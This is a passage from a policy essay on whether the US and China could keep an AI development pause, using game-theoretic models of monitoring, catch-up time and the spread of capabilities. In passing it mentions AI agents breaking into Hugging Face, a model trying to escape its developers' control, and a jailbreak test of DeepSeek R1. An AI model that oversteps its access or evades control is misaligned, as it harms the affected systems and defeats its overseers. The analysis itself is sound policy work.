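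The case in which the follower relies less on diffusion is the most worrying, because it may be closer to the truth. Published compute ratios suggest a catch-up time of about seven to nine months. In Gan's game, the agreement ends at about month eight if catching up takes nine months, and barely starts if it takes seven. More American chips or better protection against copying would therefore make an agreement easier to keep and a unilateral pause longer, which gives supporters of chip controls and supporters of a treaty more in common than they usually admit.

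An agreement between equal rivals is harder still. If two countries had equally good models and the same amount of compute, whichever cheated would immediately be ahead, so the agreement could hold only if a small lead did not matter. Gan finds that if a cheater needs the equivalent of twelve months of full-speed progress to gain a decisive advantage, the agreement lasts until month 12.4. If six months would be enough, no agreement is possible at the baseline cost of monitoring.

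### How much weight the dates can bear

Gan says that no evidence guides the values for survival and control, and the monitoring cost of 27 is just as arbitrary, so month 18.9 should not be read as a forecast. The direction of change seems solid, though. As long as chips accumulate, a country has less and less time to respond to cheating, whatever the payoffs are.

Deterrence is also a weak standard, because a country that cheats anyway at the minimum level of monitoring still has a 68% chance of getting away with it. A cautious government might insist on a 90% chance of catching a cheat in time, which would require m = ln(10)/12, or 0.19, even at the start of the pause. That is about 3.5 times as much monitoring as either country in the example would pay for.

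In the game, being overtaken counts as a defeat, although the leader in Gan's 36-month simulation fell behind and still finished first. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would gain nothing by cheating in this scenario. The game therefore assumes that a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because a government could use it for cyberattacks or to intimidate its rival.

The benefit of a mutual pause depends even more on when each country's programme is assumed to stop being dangerous. If the first country to finish makes the other's programme harmless, a 12-month mutual pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 27%, a 24-month pause to 7% and a 36-month pause to 2.3%. A 12-month pause by the leader alone lowers it to 29%, so the follower's participation adds very little in the first year, but it allows a longer pause. If each country's programme instead stays dangerous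 until it finishes, whatever the other does, a 24-month mutual pause still leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe. Most of that risk comes from the follower, whose safety research is weaker. An agreement to share safety knowledge would matter most in this second case.

Gan also replaces the game's mild risks with the much higher ones from the AI Futures Project's scenario. Racing is then so dangerous that a leader who caught the follower cheating would do better to keep waiting than to join the race. The follower knows this, so the threat to restart does not deter it, however good the monitoring is. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race has become survivable enough for the threat to be believable, and the agreement then works until month 10.4. Governments that fully understood the danger might therefore find it harder to threaten each other with a race. They could instead threaten something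 less dangerous, such as cutting off chip supplies or destroying the cheat's data centres, but Gan's game leaves out these options.

### What a five-year pause would need

Plan A's freeze lasts 60 months, nearly twice as long as the best case in Gan's table. Extending Gan's equations suggests that near the end of the fifth year, a follower that cheated would catch up in a little over one month. The two countries would have to monitor each other about six times as intensively as either would pay for in the baseline case, or cut the cost of monitoring to about a sixth of the baseline. Even with matched safety research, the cost would have to fall to about a fifth of the baseline.

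That calculation assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months for five years, more than a thousandfold in total. Compute grows more slowly in Plan A. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* puts the increase at about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, so compute doubles roughly once a year from 2033. At that rate, a cheating follower would still need between four and five months to catch up near the end of a five-year pause, and cutting the cost of monitoring by about a third would be enough. This rough figure suggests that slowing chip production would do more for a long agreement than any plausible improvement in inspections. It would also ease Forethought's main worry, that all these chips would make an intelligence explosion much faster if the deal broke down.

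Even the slower figure may be too optimistic for Plan A. Gan's pause begins when AI can do the work of machine-learning engineers, while the AI Futures Project would let development continue until AI matches the top human experts. A secret project using AI that capable to do its research could advance much faster on the same chips. And because everyone would have been publishing their research since the agreement began, the leader might have no lead left to protect it from such a project.

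Gan suggests tightening the detection standard each year, scheduling an earlier restart, or adding other safeguards. In practice, this probably means a series of short agreements. An eighteen-month treaty that required the parties to renegotiate inspections before each renewal would suit the model better than a single five-year promise, though each renewal would also give either side a chance to leave. Gan leaves repeated renewals out of the model but notes that they might help, since countries that expect to deal with each other for a long time have more reason to comply.

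### A stag hunt instead of a prisoner's dilemma

All of this assumes that a country would like to race ahead while its rival pauses. Carlsmith's example, in which rushing ahead raises the chance of extinction from 10% to 50% or 60%, does not. It is closer to what game theorists call a stag hunt, after a story in Rousseau. Several hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave and catch a hare alone. A share of the stag is worth more than a hare, so a hunter should stay if he trusts the others and leave if he doubts them.

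A government in a prisoner's dilemma has to deter its rival from cheating, while in a stag hunt it mainly has to reassure its rival that it will not cheat. Inspections are useful in both, but they can be much less thorough in a stag hunt because neither side is looking for an opportunity to cheat.

In Gan's model, little separates the two games. Gan puts the chance of catastrophe when one country advances alone at 20%. If both governments believed it was more than 34%, and the payoffs were otherwise unchanged, advancing while the other paused would be worth less than 2.5, and pausing together would be the best outcome for each. A government that valued control twice as much would need to believe the risk was more than 43%. However highly a government values control, the threshold never rises above 55%, because a mutual pause would still leave it with half the control. At Carlsmith's estimate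 of 50% to 60%, even a very ambitious government should prefer a joint pause or be close to doing so.

Fear alone does not guarantee cooperation, though. In both a stag hunt and Gan's game, mutual racing remains a stable outcome even after the two countries have signed an agreement and paid for monitoring. The agreement makes cooperation possible, but each government would still need a reason to expect the other to cooperate.

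What governments believe about the danger could therefore matter more than how well they can count chips. A credible demonstration that a model had tried to escape its developers' control might change their incentives more than a large inspection force would. Both governments would have to see the risk as high at about the same time, because if only one did, its rival could still see a prisoner's dilemma and might take advantage.

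### Where Washington and Beijing stand

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and promised a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Neither government has proposed limiting the training of AI models or counting the other's chips. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The American version calls the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese version calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both governments promised another exchange by the end of November.

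US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, but added that their interests would not always coincide. Six days later the Commerce Department announced its limits on remote access to advanced chips, which the Chinese foreign and commerce ministries both opposed.

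Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said that the two countries should strengthen their coordination on AI risks and make sure that AI "always remains under human control", according to the state newspaper Global Times in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump told the wider summit the same day that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management. He opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to the fuller quotation in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Business Standard reported the phrase as "robust regulation". On the fuller wording, he objects to international rules in particular, which is worse for a treaty than a general objection to regulation.

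The only concrete result concerned weapons. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting mentions human control but no limits on military systems. Joe Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding about nuclear weapons in 2024. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

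Press accounts of the Shenzhen summit describe the presidents' conversation but no separate session of the AI dialogue. The incident channel also seems unfinished. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported on the day of the summit that the details were still to come. Such a channel could shorten the delay between a discovery and a response, though it would not verify anything. In Gan's example, a two-month delay shortens the agreement by eight months.

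China's public statements are friendlier to cooperation than America's, but they don't amount to support for a pause. Xi has called AI development a "symphony of international cooperation" and offered developing countries help with open-source models. That policy would spread capabilities further and fit poorly with an agreement that required the two powers to restrain everyone else. Under a chip agreement, China would also have to accept foreign inspectors and, unless the terms allowed it to catch up, a permanent disadvantage in compute. The United States would have to let Chinese inspectors into the data centres of OpenAI and Google. Trump has said he sees no need for joint restraint while the United States is ahead.

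The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), a German investors' report that cites the South China Morning Post, lists AI regulation among the topics, alongside trade and Taiwan. According to the report, a result is likely on tariffs.

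## When diffusion strengthens the case for a pause and when it weakens it

No treaty to limit AI training is expected soon, so for now the question is whether American developers should slow down while others carry on. Opponents of a slowdown point to how quickly capabilities spread. Other writers argue that this spread supports a slowdown, because developers who trail the leader and learn from it will slow down too, and because defenders have little time to prepare when dangerous capabilities spread within months.

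### Slowing the leader to slow everyone

*America First*, a Substack essay from the summer of 2026, describes two common beliefs that fit badly together: that China would take the lead if American companies slowed down, and that Chinese companies keep up by copying American models. If Chinese progress depends on American progress, slowing the American models might slow AI everywhere, with "no treaty required". The Trump administration seems to hold both beliefs, since a US official has called distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed.

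The writer calls the idea speculation and admits having little evidence beyond "a few interesting tweets". One gives a researcher's rough estimate of how much American models contributed to Moonshot's Kimi K3. The writer would like somebody to measure how much of each new foreign model's ability comes from American models already on the market.

Rough estimates suggest that diffusion supplies between half and four-fifths of Chinese AI progress. If so, an American slowdown would slow Chinese laboratories only gradually, to between a fifth and a half of their present speed once they had nothing left to copy. It would therefore delay capabilities that nobody has yet much more than it would delay the spread of existing ones.

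American policy is also weakening the argument that a pause would slow China too. A Chinese laboratory that can't distil Claude or rent Nvidia chips will fall further behind, but the progress it still makes will be its own and will continue through an American pause. Cutting off this access should still help the United States on balance. ChinaTalk estimates that China would then be 13 to 14 months behind and, with nothing to copy, would need about that long to catch up.

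### What winning is worth

Trump's claim that "whoever wins AI wins" assumes that the winner keeps its lead. Alvin Graylin, an Asia Society fellow who has worked in technology in China for decades, disputes this in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. He points out that America's monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years, and he expects leads in software to be shorter still. Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Mythos Preview, largely because of its hacking ability. Soon afterwards, according to Graylin, new benchmarks showed that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was available to everyone, was about as good at hacking.

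A short lead is also hard to use militarily. Graylin writes that the US military can take more than 12 months to approve a model for national security work. He cites reports that officers planned recent operations in Iran with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then 20 months old. With delays that long, a six-month lead would end before American forces could use the leading model, so the United States would give up little by slowing down.

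This reasoning may not apply to China. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on US-China competition, warns that a government could field a new military capability in "weeks, not years". Graylin agrees that Chinese agencies face fewer delays. If both are right, a lead of a few months would be worth more to China than to the United States, and Americans could reasonably fear being overtaken even if staying ahead brought them little. Graylin also puts the gap between the two countries at two to three months, well below most estimates, without citing a source.

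In *The Race to What?*, the debate teacher Bauschard (2026) asks how a marginal advantage in models would lead to military domination when factories, energy, engineers and alliances matter too. He thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Yet Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, and Graylin recommends sensible regulation and talks with Beijing, not a pause. Doubts about the value of a lead make racing less attractive, but they don't show that anyone needs to stop.

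### How long defenders have

A dangerous capability usually appears first in a closed model, whose owner can watch its users and refuse their requests. Open-weight models have recently matched closed models four to seven months later, and anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. Defenders can use the months in between. Anthropic reports that the makers of the Firefox browser, with access to Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025.

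Suppose that banks, hospitals and software companies need nine months to adapt to each large jump in hacking ability, can deal with only one jump at a time, and start work when the closed model appears. The table shows how many months attackers would have the capability before defenders were ready, given the lag of four to seven months. The nine months and the intervals between jumps are invented.

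| Jump | One every six months | One every six months, with a worldwide one-year pause after the first | One every nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 to 5 months | 2 to 5 months | 2 to 5 months |
| Second | 5 to 8 | 2 to 5 | 2 to 5 |
| Third | 8 to 11 | 5 to 8 | 2 to 5 |
| Fourth | 11 to 14 | 8 to 11 | 2 to 5 |

When jumps in AI capabilities come faster than defenders can adapt to them, the defenders' unfinished work piles up. A single pause lets them clear the backlog once, but it builds up again when the old pace resumes. A permanently slower pace stops the backlog from growing, so this is a stronger argument for slowing development than for one long halt.

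Neither policy gets rid of the first two to five months. Slowing the frontier puts more time between one jump and the next, but it doesn't lengthen the time between the closed model and its open imitation, and may shorten it. In Gan's catch-up model, a leader running at half speed would be the only one with each new capability for about four and a half months instead of six. The middle column assumes that everybody stops. If only American companies paused, open-weight models would be closer behind them at the restart, and the figure for the second jump would be worse.

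Giving new models to defenders before releasing them to the public would help more. If laggards learn mainly from released models, as ChinaTalk argues, an extra six months before release could eventually give defenders as much as ten to thirteen months, more than the nine they need in the example. The drawback is that a few companies and their chosen partners would have far better AI than everyone else. IFP lists a widening gap between companies' internal models and public ones among the serious risks of automated AI research, because it could concentrate economic and political power.

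For some dangers, no realistic head start is enough. IFP calls a field "offense-dominant" if defences against a new capability can't be ready in time. Biology may be one, since researchers have already used AI to design working viral genomes, and a vaccine against an engineered virus could take much longer than seven months to develop, test and distribute. If such a capability would be in a downloadable model half a year after it first appeared, creating it would be nearly the same as publishing it. This seems the hardest to answer of all the arguments that diffusion favours a pause. But it supports limiting particular capabilities, and a general halt may be a clumsy way to do that.

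### Limits while few companies can break them

A government can enforce a limit more easily while only a few companies can break it, and more companies can do so as chips and methods improve. The blogger felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, adds that breaking the limit becomes more tempting, because a developer that did so could jump further ahead. Both effects are reasons to impose the limit early.

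The same blogger nevertheless opposes pausing early. The blogger argues that safety work achieves most during each risk's critical window, when a dangerous capability is close enough to study but hasn't yet arrived. A six-month pause before the window opens, like the one the 2023 letter proposed, would delay the window without lengthening it, and an overhang might even shorten it. The blogger therefore prefers adjustable limits on all the compute a company uses for research, with a tax below the limit and a cap on single training runs only as a backstop.

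A government could satisfy both arguments by counting chips and training inspectors now, while there are few sites to cover, and delaying strict limits until the critical window is near. *America First* similarly argues against an immediate worldwide slowdown but for having the tools for one ready in advance. The weakness of this approach is timing, because felipecalerof concedes that people may not recognise a critical window even when they are in it, and a government that waited for certainty could easily miss it.

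### A laggard in front

The main argument from diffusion against a pause is that defenders would lose their head start. If American companies paused for longer than their lead lasted, a laggard would build the next dangerous model, and if it published the weights, attackers would get the model on the same day as defenders. Anthropic asks what would have happened if a Chinese laboratory had been the first to build a model as good as Mythos Preview. The Chinese government would have had first access to a system that can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks. Chinese observers saw a similar danger in an American company having such a model first, and one analyst likened Mythos to a "fully automatic Gatling gun".

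Defenders lose their head start only if the pause lasts longer than the leading developers' advantage and their competitors keep going. A limit that applies to everyone delays the capability for attackers and defenders alike. Anthropic observes that Chinese companies seem to be keeping more of their best models private. If that continues, a Chinese lead would help criminals less, but it would help the Chinese state just as much.

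A pause might also let a less careful developer take the lead. Anthropic cites a test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation in which one version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. In 2025 only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results. Graylin objects that China regulates its AI industry more heavily than most countries and reviews models before release, but these reviews don't appear to have produced strong protection against misuse.

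The R1 test measured how easily people can misuse a model. It provides little evidence about whether a developer can keep control of a very capable one, and the leading American companies have a poor record of doing so. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Amodei acknowledges similar, less severe incidents at Anthropic. The test therefore gives people who fear misuse a reason to want American companies ahead, but it gives little reason to people who fear loss of control.

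A careful company that pauses on its own can lose its place to an American rival as well as a Chinese one. IFP would therefore rule out policies that systematically put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage. Amodei wants binding law because a single company that ignored voluntary rules could endanger the public, according to Diario TI. Such a law would solve the problem among American companies but not with foreign rivals. However, Amodei accepts that a company in second place can still pull its rivals towards better safety practices, as the blogger thezvi points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

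### Models already released, and models worth stealing

Neither pausing frontier training nor racing ahead stops people from misusing models they have already downloaded, and more people will be able to run those models as hardware gets cheaper. A pause in which developers simply waited would not reduce the harm from these models, but one in which they moved the freed chips and staff to customers and safety work, as IFP proposes, could, especially if part of that work went into strengthening society's defences.

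Carlsmith has estimated the risk of waiting. He assumes that civilisation faces a 0.1% chance each year of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, and that safe superintelligence would remove it. Considering only civilisation's survival, a year of delay is then worthwhile if it cuts the risk of losing control of AI by more than 0.1 percentage points. Diffusion raises that threshold. If widely available models helped people make biological weapons and pushed the yearly risk to 1%, a year's pause would have to cut the risk of losing control by more than 1 percentage point. That would still be a small reduction if the chance of losing control is as high as Carlsmith fears, and he thinks at least a few years of delay would probably be worth it under ideal conditions. He also notes that if there is to be a pause, a growing biological threat is a reason to have it earlier.

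Theft is a separate problem. felipecalerof warns that spending longer near a dangerous capability gives spies more chances to steal the model, and that waiting without doing useful work could leave the world worse off. Suppose thieves have a 2% chance each month of stealing the strongest model's weights. Over a one-year pause, their chance of success would be 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%. If the company used the time to halve the monthly chance, that would fall to about 11%. A company that kept racing would face the same monthly risk, but thieves would have stronger models to steal.

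The timing of a pause matters a great deal. If developers stop before they have trained a dangerous model, there is no dangerous model to steal. If they already have one in their data centres, security has to come first, and there is a lot to fix. Anthropic recently found and corrected more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, according to Diario TI, which shows both how much a company can fix in a short time and how many weaknesses its systems had.

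### Power over many laggards

As more developers become able to cross a limit, enforcing it requires power over more people. Carlsmith, who supports restraint, counts this among his main worries. One company can slow down without anyone gaining new powers, but a worldwide limit requires a body able to stop holdouts, and he is unsure whether the world should want one even if it made AI much safer. He also doubts that governments could maintain a complete halt for decades, given how many actors could eventually build dangerous AI.

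Kumari (2026) observes in *AI slow down* that if the United States and China set the pace of development, the rest of the world may have little say in the rules. Global Times and China Daily both suspect the Americans of wanting to make the rules alone. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes Global Times describing Amodei's plan as an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" in advanced technology.

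This objection grows stronger the longer a pause lasts. Inspecting a few dozen very large data centres for a year intrudes on only a handful of companies. After ten years of better chips and methods, the same limit might require inspectors to search universities and small firms. But leaving development unrestricted can also concentrate power, if one company automates its research and pulls far ahead. A short limit aimed at the largest developers seems less dangerous in this respect than a very long pause or no limit.

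### Anthropic's case for a long lead

Anthropic's May 2026 paper, the fullest account of what a lead would be worth, describes two possible versions of 2028. In the first, the United States has stopped chip smuggling, closed foreign data centres to Chinese developers and cracked down on distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. When an American company makes an advance as large as Mythos Preview, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. In the second, the loopholes remain open, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China puts them to use faster across its economy and armed forces. Chinese companies also win customers abroad with cheap models that run on older chips.

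Anthropic expects the competition to continue without a permanent winner on four fronts: the quality of models, their use at home, their spread abroad and each country's political stability. It puts quality first but accepts that a country with weaker models could gain the advantage by using them better. A pause that moved chips from training to serving customers could therefore help the United States on two fronts, use at home and spread abroad, a possibility that supporters of a US lead seldom mention.

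A large lead would also leave more room for caution. Anthropic argues that when two countries are level, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate. Four months later, Amodei called on the industry to slow down. The two positions are consistent if a country can use its lead to slow down. Amodei wants an extra year or two for alignment research, and a lead of 12 to 24 months would allow almost exactly that. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that he still called for a lead "as large as possible". According to Kumari, he also accepts that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows.

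They fit less well on two points. The long lead is part of a scenario for 2028, while Amodei wants companies to slow down now, when the lead is only a few months. And the paper predicted that the lead would grow because American companies have more chips, can run more experiments and will increasingly use their models to build the next ones. In September Amodei wrote that companies should pursue this self-improvement "very carefully, if at all". If they follow that advice, the American lead will lose one of its expected sources of growth.

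The attack on Hugging Face and the faster progress he describes both came after May, which explains his change of emphasis. So far, though, Anthropic has given up little of its lead. It has postponed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security. Lifland estimates that delaying one run by that long would put off dangerous capabilities by only a few days.

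Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength. He also asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. Anthropic believes a large lead would make Beijing more willing to cooperate on safety. It might, but a government that expected to fall permanently behind would also have more reason to steal models or refuse any agreement that froze the gap.

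### Assumptions that change the answer

How much one assumption matters in this dispute can depend on the others. If rivals join a pause, their dependence on American models matters much less, at least until somebody breaks the agreement. If safety work takes five years, even a very dependent rival will probably catch up before the work is done. And someone who mainly fears what criminals can do with today's downloadable models may consider the question of who leads irrelevant.

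| Question | Diffusion strengthens the case for a pause if | Diffusion weakens it if |
|---|---|---|
| How far do laggards depend on the leader? | They owe most of their progress to it, so they slow down when it does | They do most of their own research and keep going at nearly full speed |
| Is the main danger misuse or loss of control? | It is loss of control, or misuse of abilities that no model has yet | It is misuse of models that people have already downloaded, or of new ones from a less careful leader |
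| How long does the safety work need? | It needs less time than the lead lasts, which for the United States alone is probably seven months to a year | It needs several years and rivals have not stopped |
| Do rivals join? | They do, and few enough developers are near the limit for inspectors to watch them all | They keep racing, and one of them builds the next dangerous model first |
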